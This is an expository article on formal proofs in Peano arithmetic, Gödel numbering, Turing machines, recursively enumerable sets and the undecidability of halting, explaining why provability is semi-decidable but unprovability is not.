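# Recursively enumerable sets and the limits of proof-checking programs: why provability is semi-decidable but unprovability is not

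## What is a formal proof, and how does a program check one?

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) with addition and multiplication. A proof in PA, written out in full formal detail, is a finite text that a computer program can check symbol by symbol. A program can therefore also confirm that a statement is provable, by trying every possible text in turn and stopping when one is a correct proof of the statement. If a proof exists, the search eventually finds it. If none exists, the search runs forever without ever showing that there is no proof. Logicians have proved that, if PA is free of contradiction, no program can confirm unprovability as dependably, by stopping with the right answer whenever a statement has no proof.

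That is a claim about every program anyone could ever write, so it needs exact definitions of "proof" and "program", which logicians supplied between 1879 and 1936. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* trace the first complete proof system to Gottlob Frege's *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, and the first one for pure first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges over objects but not over their properties, to David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann in 1928. As Hetzl recounts in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2026), Hilbert noticed that a proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock, even when it is about infinite sets or real numbers. He hoped to study those strings and show that no contradiction could ever come out of them. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 ended that hope, but logicians still treat proofs as finite objects, and everything below depends on this.

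### The language and the axioms

The language of PA has the symbols 0, S ("the next number after"), +, × and =. It also has the logical symbols ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then") and ∀ ("for all"), together with brackets and variables x, y, z. The number 1 is written S0, 2 is written SS0, and so on. A ∧ B ("A and B") is an abbreviation for ¬(A → ¬B), and ∃x A ("there is an x such that A") is an abbreviation for ¬∀x ¬A. A formula with a variable that no ∀ governs, such as x + 0 = x, is neither true nor false, because the variable stands for no particular number. A *sentence* is a formula with no such variable.

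A tutorial sheet, *Peano Arithmetic* (2009), gives six single axioms and one pattern for making more. The labels P1 to P6 are for convenience.

- P1: ∀x ¬(Sx = 0). Zero does not come after any number.
- P2: ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y). Different numbers have different successors.
- P3: ∀x (x + 0 = x). Adding zero changes nothing.
- P4: ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)). Adding the successor of y gives the successor of what adding y gives.
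- P5: ∀x (x × 0 = 0). Multiplying by zero gives zero.
- P6: ∀x∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x). Multiplying by the successor of y adds one more x.
- Induction: (Φ(0) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Φ(Sx))) → ∀x Φ(x), for every formula Φ.

P3 and P4 give rules for computing sums, and P5 and P6 give rules for computing products. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (2013) describes the natural numbers as one endless sequence that never circles back and leaves no "stray" numbers outside it. P1 and P2 prevent circling back, and induction rules out stray numbers as far as formulas can.

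Induction in Peano arithmetic (PA) is a schema, a pattern with a blank marked Φ. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Peano Arithmetic*, replacing Φ with any formula of the language and adding a ∀ at the front for each variable that is still free gives an axiom. There are infinitely many formulas, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A program can still check proofs in PA because it never has to go through the list of axioms.

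### The rules

Axioms about numbers are useful only with rules for drawing conclusions from them. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives seven patterns for purely logical axioms. In these patterns, A, B and C stand for any formulas that make the whole line a sentence; t, t₁ and t₂ stand for terms without variables, such as S0 + 0; and A(x/t) is the formula A with t in place of every free occurrence of x.

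- L1: A → (B → A)
- L2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- L3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)
- L4: ∀x A → A(x/t)
- L5: ∀x (A → B) → (A → ∀x B), if x is not loose in A
- L6: t = t
- L7: t₁ = t₂ → (A(x/t₁) → A(x/t₂))

L4 lets us go from a claim about every number to the same claim about a particular one. L7 lets us replace equals with equals. The remaining patterns cover routine reasoning with "if", "not" and "for all".

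Two rules produce new lines from old ones. *Modus ponens* allows the step from A and A → B to B. *Generalisation* allows the step from a sentence about an arbitrary object to the same sentence about all objects. The spare constants a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, which no axiom of arithmetic mentions, stand for arbitrary objects. A proof of something about a₁ therefore uses no special fact about a₁, so the same thing holds of everything. Generalisation must be restricted to these constants. PA proves 0 + 0 = 0, so generalising from 0 would give ∀x (x + x = x), which is false.

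A *proof* in PA is then a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom of arithmetic, is an instance of L1 to L7, or follows from earlier sentences by one of the two rules. It proves its last sentence. Textbooks differ in the details. For example, an Oxford lecture, *A formal system for Predicate Calculus*, generalises over variables and allows equals to replace equals only in the simplest formulas, but the same sentences are provable.

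### Checking that one and one make two

Here is a complete proof of S0 + S0 = SS0.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | P4 |
| 2 | ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) → ∀y (S0 + Sy = S(S0 + y)) | L4, S0 for x |
| 3 | ∀y (S0 + Sy = S(S0 + y)) | modus ponens, 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ∀y (S0 + Sy = S(S0 + y)) → S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | L4, 0 for y |
| 5 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | modus ponens, 3 and 4 |
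| 6 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | P3 |
| 7 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) → S0 + 0 = S0 | L4, S0 for x |
| 8 | S0 + 0 = S0 | modus ponens, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S0 + 0 = S0 → (S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) → S0 + S0 = SS0) | L7 |
| 10 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) → S0 + S0 = SS0 | modus ponens, 8 and 9 |
| 11 | S0 + S0 = SS0 | modus ponens, 5 and 10 |

The third column is for human readers, since a checking program can find the reasons itself. Line 1 matches P4 character for character. Line 2 matches none of P1 to P6, so the program tries the patterns and finds that L4 fits. Line 3 is neither an axiom nor an instance of a pattern, so the program looks among the earlier lines for some B and B → (line 3), and finds them in lines 1 and 2. It continues this way to line 11, where it finds lines 5 and 10, and then checks that line 11 is the sentence the proof is meant to prove.

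Checking a line against an axiom pattern always ends, because the line itself contains everything the program needs. This holds even for L4, which allows infinitely many terms t, because the program can find t in the line. In line 7, the program takes the part before the arrow, removes the ∀x, and compares x + 0 = x with S0 + 0 = S0. The first x lines up with S0, so S0 is the only candidate for t. The program then replaces every loose x with S0 and confirms that the two equations match. In line 9, the opening equation fixes t₁ as S0 + 0 and t₂ as S0, so the program only has to check that the two later equations differ in nothing but a swap of one for the other. An induction axiom ends in ∀x Φ(x), so the program can read off Φ, rebuild the whole axiom, and compare it with the line.

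The rules are also easy to check, because each one refers only to earlier lines. In an eleven-line text, there are 330 ways to choose a line and an ordered pair of different earlier lines, so checking modus ponens takes at most 330 comparisons. Generalisation takes fewer. Longer texts take more work, but one can compute an upper bound on that work from the text's length before starting. The checker therefore halts on every input with a yes or a no.

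When the checker rejects a text, that means only that this text is not a valid proof. If someone miscopies line 8 as S0 + 0 = 0, the checker rejects the text at that line, but the correct version still proves S0 + S0 = SS0. To show with the checker that a sentence has no proof, one would have to rule out every possible text, and the checker handles only one at a time.

Proofs by induction also use the second rule. The 2009 tutorial's example is ∀x (0 + x = x), which differs from P3 because the zero is on the left. The base case, 0 + 0 = 0, comes from P3. For the step, let a be a spare constant. P4 gives 0 + Sa = S(0 + a), and if 0 + a = a, then L7 gives 0 + Sa = Sa. This proves 0 + a = a → 0 + Sa = Sa. Generalisation extends this to all x, and the induction axiom then gives ∀x (0 + x = x). Without induction, P1 to P6 prove 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + S0 = S0, 0 + SS0 = SS0 and every other single case,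 but not the general statement.

Formal proofs quickly get long, and their length depends on the rules. The notes *Formal proofs*, which use a somewhat different system, prove 2 + 2 = 4 in 23 lines. A companion page, *A formal proof*, mentions a 56-line proof by Hofstadter that the order of addition does not matter. Proof assistants such as Lean, the programs mathematicians now use for computer-checked proofs, fill in most of this detail automatically, and a small checker inspects the result.

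### Proofs as numbers

Gödel's contribution was to replace texts by numbers. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains his method. First give each symbol a number: 0 gets 1, S gets 2, + gets 3, × gets 4, = gets 5, and so on through the list. Then take the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 … in order and use the symbol numbers as exponents. The string 0 = 0 has symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. The nine symbols of S0 + S0 = SS0 give

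2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7² × 11¹ × 13⁵ × 17² × 19² × 23¹ = 720,326,954,760,913,500.

Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorization, so a program can recover the text from its code. Many numbers don't encode any text. The number 7, for example, would have to encode a text whose first three symbols are missing.

A whole proof can be coded the same way, with the codes of its lines as exponents. The sentence 0 = 0 is an instance of L6, so it has a one-line proof, and the code of that proof is 2²⁴³⁰, a number with 732 digits. Such codes are too large to use in practice, but other schemes give smaller ones. Hetzl codes a pair of numbers x and y as (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y and builds formulas up from pairs. In that scheme the term 0 has the code 1 and S0 has the code 32. Any scheme works if a program can translate expressions into codes and back.

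"The theorems of PA" now refers to a set of numbers, the codes of all sentences that have a proof. The eighteen-digit number above is in this set. If PA is free of contradiction, the number 85,050, which codes 0 = S0, is not. The checker is now a test of whether a number p codes a proof of the sentence that a number m codes. This test always ends. A number m is in the set exactly when some p passes the test with it. The difficulty is that there is no limit on how large p may have to be.

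### What counts as a program

From here on, a program is a Turing machine, a simple device Alan Turing described in 1936. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents it, the machine has an endless tape of cells, each blank or marked with a stroke, and a head that stands over one cell. At each step the machine reads the cell, writes a stroke or a blank there, moves one cell left or right, and goes into one of finitely many internal states. A finite table determines these actions from the current state and symbol, and the machine halts if the table has no entry for them.

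A machine with three states can tell whether a number, written as a row of strokes, is even or odd. It halts with one stroke if the number is even and two if it is odd. It starts in state 0 at the left end of the row. When it reads a stroke in state 0 or 1, it erases the stroke, moves right and switches to the other of those two states. When it reads a blank in state 0, it writes a stroke, moves right and enters state 2, which has no instructions, so it halts. When it reads a blank in state 1, it writes a stroke, moves right and enters state 0. Given two strokes, the machine erases both, reaches the blank in state 0, writes one stroke and halts. Given three, it erases them all and reaches the blank in state 1, so it writes a stroke, enters state 0, reads another blank, writes a second stroke and halts.

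Turing also designed a *universal* machine, which takes a coded description of any other machine and an input for it, then simulates that machine step by step. A program can therefore treat other programs as data, as an interpreter does.

According to the *Church–Turing thesis*, anything a person could compute by following a fixed mechanical method, some Turing machine can compute too. Hetzl points out that this is not a mathematical theorem, since "mechanical method" is an informal notion, but the many definitions of computation have all turned out to describe the same functions.

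### Sets that programs can decide or list

A set is *decidable* if some program, given any item, halts and correctly determines whether the item is in the set. The machine just described decides the set of even numbers. The set of pairs (p, m) in which p codes a PA proof of sentence m is also decidable. "Recursive" and "computable" mean the same as "decidable".

A set is *recursively enumerable*, or r.e., if some program lists all its members, in any order, with each appearing after a finite time. The program may run for ever. Equivalently, some program halts on exactly the members of the set, which is Hetzl's definition. For example, the set of programs that halt when started on a blank tape is r.e., because a universal machine can run any given program and confirm that it belongs to the set if it halts. If the program never halts, this method never gives an answer. "Computably enumerable"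 (c.e.) and "semi-decidable" are synonyms for r.e., and "semi-decidable" reflects that an answer is guaranteed only for members of the set.

The *complement* of a set is everything of the relevant kind that is not in the set. Among whole numbers, the complement of the even numbers is the set of odd numbers. Among sentences of arithmetic, the complement of the theorems of PA is the set of sentences that have no proof in PA, including false ones like 0 = S0.

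### Provable, refutable, independent

A sentence is *provable* in a theory if it has a proof from the theory's axioms. For example, S0 + S0 = SS0 is provable in PA. A sentence is *refutable* if its negation is provable. S0 + S0 = S0 is refutable in PA because, together with the eleven lines above, it implies SS0 = S0. By P2, it follows that S0 = 0, which contradicts P1.

A sentence is *independent* of a theory if neither the sentence nor its negation is provable in it. For example, 0 = S0 is independent of the theory that has no arithmetic axioms, only logic. Logic alone proves only sentences that are true in every world. The sentence 0 = S0 is false in the natural numbers, and its negation is false in a world whose only object is 0, where S0 is also 0. Hetzl's example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of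 real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. P1 alone is consistent, because it is true of the natural numbers and a proof never leads from truths to a contradiction. Adding 0 = S0 as a second axiom makes the theory inconsistent. An inconsistent theory is useless as a guide to what is true, because it proves every sentence. Logic proves A → (¬A → B) for any B, so if a theory proves both A and ¬A, two uses of modus ponens give B. A theory is therefore consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

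### Σ1 sentences

The last two terms concern *Σ1 sentences* (read "sigma-one"), which have the form ∃x φ(x), where every quantifier inside φ has an upper limit, as in "for all y up to x". One can test φ(x) for a given x by a finite calculation, so a Σ1 sentence says that some number passes a mechanical test. An example is "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes", since one can test each candidate by trying all pairs of primes below it. "This program halts after some number of steps" also has this form, and so does "some p codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code m". Anyone can confirm a true Σ1 sentence by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes, but if the sentence is false, this search never ends.

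A theory is *Σ1-sound* if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. PA is Σ1-sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and true axioms have only true consequences. Consistency is a weaker condition. For example, the theory whose single axiom is ∃x (Sx = 0) is consistent, because the axiom holds in clock arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. But the theory is not Σ1-sound, because its axiom is a Σ1 sentence that is false of the natural numbers, none of which has 0 as its successor.

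## How can a program list every theorem of Peano arithmetic?

The search used to confirm a single theorem of PA will list every theorem if the program prints each one it finds and keeps going. This works because the checker always halts and there are only finitely many texts of any given length.

### Trying every text

The program needs a fixed, finite alphabet. Sixteen symbols are enough: 0, S, +, ×, =, ¬, →, ∀, the two brackets, x, y, z, the letter a for spare constants, a stroke ′ for making further variables and constants (x′, x″, a′ and so on), and a line break. Logicians call a program that lists a set an *enumerator*, and the one for PA is short:

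    for L = 1, 2, 3, ... without end
        for each text of L symbols, in alphabetical order
            run the checker on the text
            if it is a correct proof and its last line has no a
                print its last line

The condition about the letter a is there because a proof may include lines such as a = a, which contain a spare constant and so are not sentences of PA.

The outer loop runs over lengths because in plain dictionary order, with 0 as the first letter, the program would never get past the texts 0, 00, 000 and so on to reach any text beginning with S. When it goes by length first, every text has only finitely many texts before it. With the symbols in the order given above, the first theorem printed is 0 = 0, which is the 337th text, and the next is S0 = S0, which is the 136,481st. At seven symbols the program prints 0 = 0 again, because the same equation written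 on two lines is also a correct proof. Every theorem is printed infinitely often in this way, but the program can avoid repeats by comparing each new line with the old ones before printing it.

Nothing except theorems appears on the list, since the program prints a line only after the checker has accepted a proof that ends with it. Every theorem does appear. It has a proof, that proof is a text of some length L, and the number of texts of that length or less is

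16 + 16² + … + 16ᴸ = (16ᴸ⁺¹ − 16)/15.

The checker spends a finite time on each of these texts, so the program reaches the proof after a finite time. If the checker ran forever on even one bad text, the program would get stuck there and never check any longer text.

### What the list costs

There are 16⁵⁰ texts of 50 symbols, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion texts a second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years to check them all. Even the eleven-line proof that one and one make two has 221 symbols, counting the line breaks, and there are about 10²⁶⁶ texts of that length. There may be a shorter proof, but line 2 of that one alone takes 35 symbols.

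So nobody will ever learn arithmetic by running this program, but ignoring practical limits helps logicians prove what computers cannot do. Smith counts a procedure as computable even if it would take longer to run than the universe will last. He defends this by noting that the later results in his book are mostly proofs that programs cannot do things. If no program can do a job with unlimited time and memory, no real computer can do it either, however fast it is.

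The enumerator is also awkward to build as a Turing machine. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) wanted a machine with few states that would run forever unless the set theory ZFC contained a contradiction. The obvious design is to list the theorems of ZFC and halt on a contradiction. They call this conceptually simple, but it requires writing a program that handles the axioms and rules and then translating it into a huge number of states.

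### Turing's machine K

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the paper that introduced his machines, claimed that one can construct a machine K which "will find all the provable formulae" of Hilbert's functional calculus, which is pure first-order logic. He added in a footnote that he had found a description of such a machine. He did not print the description, but he explained in another footnote how the machine works, and it does not go through texts.

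He started from what he called a *choice machine*. An ordinary machine's table fixes every move. A choice machine sometimes stops and waits for an outside operator to choose how it goes on. That suits formal proofs, because at each point the rules permit many next lines and someone has to pick one. Turing supposed that every choice is between two options, 0 and 1. This loses nothing, since two such choices pick one option out of four, three pick one out of eight, and so on. A proof then corresponds to a finite sequence of choices i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, and Turing gave that sequence the number

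2ⁿ + i₁2ⁿ⁻¹ + i₂2ⁿ⁻² + … + iₙ.

A proof's number, written in binary, is a 1 followed by the operator's choices. The choices 1, 0, 1 give 1101, which is thirteen. The leading 1 distinguishes sequences such as 0 and 00, which become 10 and 100 in binary, or two and four. To carry out proof thirteen, the machine writes 13 in binary, drops the leading 1 and uses the remaining digits as the choices. An automatic machine can therefore carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on without an operator.

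Unlike a search through all texts, K makes only moves that the rules permit, so it never tries strings like ))0+. The number of possibilities still grows exponentially, though. A proof that takes 200 binary choices is one of 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, as many as there are 50-symbol texts in the sixteen-symbol alphabet.

Turing used K to argue that his machines can compute any sequence of 0s and 1s that axioms determine digit by digit. Suppose that for every n the axioms prove either "the n-th digit is 1" or "the n-th digit is 0", and never both. To find the n-th digit, a machine runs K and compares every formula it finds with these two statements. One of them must eventually turn up, and the machine then prints the matching digit and goes on to the next. The method depends on the guarantee that one of the two is provable. Turing remarked that if every formula were either provable or refutable,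 K would settle every question of provability in the same way.

### Post's generated sets

The same kind of procedure can list sets that have nothing to do with proofs. Emil Post studied the general idea in *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems* (1944), a lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He called a set *generated* if fixed mechanical processes write down each of its members at some time and mark it as belonging, after which it stays in the set. One of his examples is 1, 2, 8, 2048, …, in which each new number is 2 raised to the sum of all the numbers before it. The next number, 2²⁰⁵⁹, has 620 digits, but the same rule still tells us how to compute the hundredth.

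Post gave the informal term "generated set" an exact counterpart, "recursively enumerable set". A set is recursively enumerable if it is empty or if its members are the values f(1), f(2), f(3), … of some computable function f. Post's claim that every generated set is recursively enumerable is related to the Church–Turing thesis. Neither can be proved, because each connects an informal notion to an exact one.

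The processes can be extremely simple. Post worked with strings of the symbols 1 and b, and with rules that remove a given piece from the front of a string and attach another given piece at the end. If the starting string is 11 and the only rule is "remove 1 from the front, attach 111 at the end", the strings produced are 11, 1111, 111111 and so on, which stand for the positive even numbers. Post stated that every recursively enumerable set of positive integers can be generated from some starting string by a finite list of such rules. A longer list can therefore generate the codes of the theorems of PA.

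His example from ordinary mathematics is Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and unknowns. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method that would determine, for any such equation, whether it has a solution. A program can check by arithmetic whether particular numbers solve a particular equation, so it can list the equations that have solutions. Take x² = 61y² + 1, with x and y positive. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that tries pairs in order of their larger number finds it after about 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

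The same program runs forever on x² = 3y + 2, because a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3 and the right-hand side leaves 2. A person can see this, but the program only tries pairs of numbers, so it never produces that argument. Post compared the solvable equations with the theorems of a formal logic, as two generated sets whose members are easy to confirm, and wrote that Hilbert's problem "begs for an unsolvability proof". Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970.

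### From a list to a recogniser, and back

A program that halts on exactly the members of a set is a *recogniser* for it. To recognise the theorems of PA, a program can run the enumerator and halt if the given sentence appears. Lu and Gorrie (2014), in *Scribe Notes*, instead search the proofs directly until one proves the given sentence. The version in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) counts through the natural numbers, treats each one in binary as the contents of a text file, and checks whether the file is a proof.

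The recogniser can also output the proof it finds. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Matos (2014), in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?*, points out that every theorem has a proof whose complexity exceeds the theorem's own by at most a fixed constant. This is because a program that prints a theorem t can be combined with the search program, whose length is the same for every theorem, to print a proof of t. The proof may be far too long to write down, but "the first proof of t in the list" describes it completely.

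Turning a recogniser into an enumerator is harder. Suppose R halts on exactly the members of some set, and we want to list them. At stage n, we start R on item n and advance every unfinished run by one step. Whenever a run halts, we print its item. Programmers call this *dovetailing*. If we instead finished each run before starting the next, we would get stuck at the first item not in the set. In the table below, R halts on item 2 after four steps and on item 4 after one step, and never halts on items 1, 3 and 5.

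| Stage | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | | | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1, halts | | 4 |
| 5 | step 5 | step 4, halts | step 3 | | step 1 | 2 |

If R halts on item k after s steps, the program outputs the item at stage k + s − 1. If item 3 needs 1,000 steps, for example, the program outputs it at stage 1,002, after at most 502,503 steps of R in total. Items on which R never halts take up a growing share of the work, but they do not prevent the program from outputting the others.

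Post's definition requires a function with a value f(n) for every n, but dovetailing produces no output at some stages. Smith fixes one member of the set beforehand and returns it whenever there is nothing new. With this change, having an enumerator is equivalent to having a recogniser.

In the table, item 4 comes out before item 2. The order matters because, by a result of the logician Stephen Kleene that Post reports, an infinite set of positive integers is decidable exactly when some program can list it in increasing order without repeats. Given such a program, one can test whether 57 is in the set by running it until it prints 57 or a larger number. Given a decidable set, a program can test 1, 2, 3 and so on and print the numbers that pass. The enumerator for PA goes through proofs by length, and a short sentence may have only very long proofs, so however long the list gets, one can't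 conclude from a sentence's absence that it will never appear.

### Which axioms can the enumerator handle?

The same method works for any other set of axioms, provided that a program can decide whether a given line is an axiom, so that the checker still halts on every text. The set of axioms can be infinite. PA's has to be, because no finite set of axioms yields the same theorems, as Hilary Putnam mentions in a 1965 article from which Matos transcribes long passages.

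Listing the theorems does not require decidable axioms. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Coding Proofs* observes that to generate the consequences of some axioms, we must be able to recognise the axioms, but not the sentences that are not axioms. Suppose a program lists the axioms as B₁, B₂, B₃, … in no helpful order. A checker that meets an unfamiliar line may then wait for ever for it to appear in the list. Dovetailing avoids this. At stage n, the program runs the axiom-lister for n steps and checks all texts of up to n symbols, accepting as axioms only those listed so far, so every stage ends. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so from some stage on the lister has produced all of them, and the proof passes.

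As an artificial example, we can number all programs and take as axioms the equations n = n for which program n halts. All these equations already follow from pure logic, so the theory itself is uninteresting, but its axioms are hard to recognise. To find out whether 57 = 57 is an axiom, we would have to find out whether program 57 halts.

William Craig showed in 1953 that if a program can list a theory's axioms B₁, B₂, B₃, …, then the theory also has a decidable set of axioms. His method keeps B₁, replaces B₂ by B₂ ∧ B₂ and B₃ by B₃ ∧ B₃ ∧ B₃, and in general replaces Bᵢ by i copies of itself joined with "and". The theorems stay the same, since a sentence and any number of copies of it imply each other. To decide whether a formula is one of the new axioms, a program first compares it with B₁. If they differ, the formula is an axiom only when it consists of k copies of some sentence B, with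 k at least 2, and B is the same as Bₖ. The program can check this by running the lister until it produces Bₖ.

Suppose 57 = 57 is twelfth in the list. Then twelve copies of it together form an axiom, but eleven or thirteen copies do not. On its own, 57 = 57 is no longer an axiom, though it is still a theorem. A program that searches the whole list for 57 = 57 might never stop, but a program that generates the list only up to the twelfth item always will. The method works because each new axiom encodes its place in the list, and repetition is only one way to do this. The lecture notes *Computability theory* suggest wrapping the i-th axiom in i pairs of redundant brackets. MIT OpenCourseWare puts a redundant "for all" in front, with i as the number of its variable.

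The test can still be slow, since the lister may take an immense time to reach its twelfth item. Matos describes a refinement in which the number of copies encodes the whole computation that led the lister to that axiom. The checker then only has to verify a finished computation, and it can limit its work in advance. Matos considers it undesirable that the new axioms depend on which program lists the old ones and are full of information about that program. The axioms are impractical, but Craig's theorem is only about which theories have decidable axioms.

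Craig's trick also works for the statements about whole numbers that ZFC proves, usually by way of infinite sets that the language of PA cannot mention. A program can list the theorems of ZFC, keep those that translate sentences of PA's language, and translate them back. Applying the trick to the resulting list gives a decidable set of axioms, written entirely with 0, S, +, × and the logical symbols, that proves exactly what ZFC proves about addition and multiplication. The same procedure works for any collection of sentences that a program can list and that already contains all its own logical consequences. *Degrees of formal systems* accordingly states Craig's theorem as the claim that a theory is axiomatizable if and only if it is recursively enumerable.

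## Why can no program list the statements that Peano arithmetic cannot prove?

The enumerator for PA never confirms that a sentence is unprovable, but this alone does not rule out a program that does. Two searches through the whole numbers illustrate how a different method may stop with an answer when one search runs forever.

### One search that ends and one that does not

The program that tries pairs in order eventually solves x² = 61y² + 1 with x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, but mathematicians have solved it by hand. Pierre de Fermat posed the problem in a letter of February 1657. Katscher's *Extracting Square Roots Made Easy* translates the letter, in which Fermat wrote that he had picked one of the smallest numbers to avoid giving his correspondent too much trouble. According to MacTutor's *Pell's equation*, the Indian mathematician Bhaskara II had studied the same equation 500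 years earlier.

The solution comes from a smaller pair of numbers that gives −1 instead of 1. Waldschmidt's *On the so-called Pell-Fermat Equation* gives this pair as 29,718 and 3,805, since 29,718² − 61 × 3,805² = −1. Whenever a² − 61b² = −1, the numbers x = a² + 61b² and y = 2ab satisfy x² − 61y² = (a² − 61b²)² = 1. Substituting 29,718 for a and 3,805 for b gives the two large numbers above. A program that looked for the smaller pair would need to try fewer than a billion pairs.

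It is not obvious that the search ends for other equations of the form x² = dy² + 1. Lenstra (2008), in *Solving the Pell equation*, writes that Euler and his Indian and English predecessors took it for granted that their method always produces a solution, when all that is obvious is that it finds one if one exists. Joseph-Louis Lagrange published the first proof that there is a solution for every positive whole number d that is not a square. If d is a square, there is no solution, because no two positive squares differ by 1. So a program can tell whether such an equation has a solution by checking whether d is a square, without searching.

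Now take x² = 2y², again with x and y positive. A search meets near misses without end, such as 7² = 2 × 5² − 1 and 99² = 2 × 70² + 1, but it never finds a solution. Miller and Montague (2009), in *Irrationality From The Book*, present an argument by Stanley Tennenbaum that shows why. Suppose a² = 2b². Then a lies between b and 2b, so 2b − a and a − b are both positive. They also solve the equation, because

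(2b − a)² − 2(a − b)² = 2b² − a² = 0.

The new solution is smaller than the old one, since 2b − a is less than a. Repeating the step would give smaller and smaller solutions forever. But positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever, so no solution exists.

PA can prove this too, but it needs a fairly strong form of induction. Kovalyov (2023), in *Analogues of Shepherdson's Theorem for a language with exponentiation*, shows that if the induction axioms cover only quantifier-free formulas, the result cannot be proved, even with a symbol for powers added to the language.

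There are also general ways to recognise that a program will never stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, remark that a repeating loop can be detected. If a Turing machine returns to the same state, with the same tape and head position, it will repeat the same steps forever, and an observer who keeps a record of the run will notice. The program that looks for x² = 2y² never repeats itself, because the numbers it tries keep growing, so we needed Tennenbaum's argument to show that it never stops. A program could have many such arguments built in, and it could also search for new ones. To show that no program can list the unprovable sentences of PA, we need a proof that covers every possible method.

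### Listing a set and its complement

The proof starts from a theorem that Post stated in his 1944 lecture: a set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are recursively enumerable. The only part of this theorem that Post could find in print was a corollary by Barkley Rosser.

If a program decides the set S, we can list both S and its complement. We run the program on 1, 2, 3 and so on. Printing the numbers it accepts lists S, and printing the numbers it rejects lists the complement.

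For the other half, suppose program A lists S and program B lists the complement. To find out whether 57 is in S, we alternate between the programs, running each for one step at a time. Since 57 is either in S or in the complement, one of them will eventually print it, though we cannot say beforehand how long this will take. If A prints it, the answer is yes, and if B prints it, the answer is no. We have to alternate, as in dovetailing, because A may run forever without printing 57.

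Let A be a program that lists the theorems of PA. If some program B listed the sentences that PA does not prove, we could decide whether PA proves a given sentence by running A and B in alternation until one of them listed it. So to show that B cannot exist, it is enough to show that provability in PA is undecidable.

### No program decides halting

It is easiest to prove undecidability for questions about programs, because a program can take the text of any program as its input, including its own. Hamkins and Nenu give the standard argument. Suppose there were a program H that, given any program p and any input n, always stopped and correctly reported whether p halts on n. We could then write another program, q:

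    on input p:
        use H to find out whether p halts on input p
        if it does, loop forever
        if it does not, stop

Suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, H outputs that it halts, and q then loops forever. If q does not halt, H outputs that it does not, and q then stops. Both cases are contradictory, and q takes only a few lines to write given H, so H cannot exist. Correcting H's answer about q does not help, because the corrected H leads to a different q.

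Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each cell records whether that program halts on that input. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text. Given any program's text, q does the opposite of what that program does on it, so q's row would differ from every row of the table. This is a contradiction, because q is a program and must have a row. Post applied the same idea to sets. He listed all the r.e. sets and defined a set U that contains n exactly when the n-th r.e. set does. U is r.e., because a program can generate all the listed sets side by side and add n to U when n appears in the n-th set. For every n, the complement of U contains n exactly when the n-th set does not, so the complement is not r.e.

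The argument relies on H always giving an answer. If H just simulates p on n and reports when p halts, then q, given its own text, waits forever for a report. So q does not halt, H has reported nothing false, and there is no contradiction.

Kleene gave the familiar form of this proof in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. People often credit the proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing's machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can tell which ones do. He knew of a quick proof by contradiction but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he described what would happen inside a particular machine.

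Suppose a machine D can pick out the machines that print digits forever. Turing considered a machine that uses D to test every machine description in order, and prints the first digit of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each of these steps ends, so this machine also prints digits forever, and D must pass it. Say it is the 40th machine to pass. To print its 40th digit, it has to work out the first 40 digits of its own output, including the one it is trying to print. It therefore gets stuck after 39 digits, which contradicts the conclusion that it prints forever, so D cannot exist. From this Turing deduced that no machine can tell whether a given machine will ever print a 0. Hamkins and Nenu regard that as almost the same problem as halting, since one can rewrite a machine to stop when it would have printed its first 0.

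The halting problem remains undecidable even if every program starts on a blank tape. Given p and n, we can write a program that puts n on the tape and then runs p. This program halts exactly when p halts on n, so a method for deciding halting on blank tapes would also decide whether any p halts on any n. From here on, "M halts" means that machine M halts when started on a blank tape, unless an input is given.

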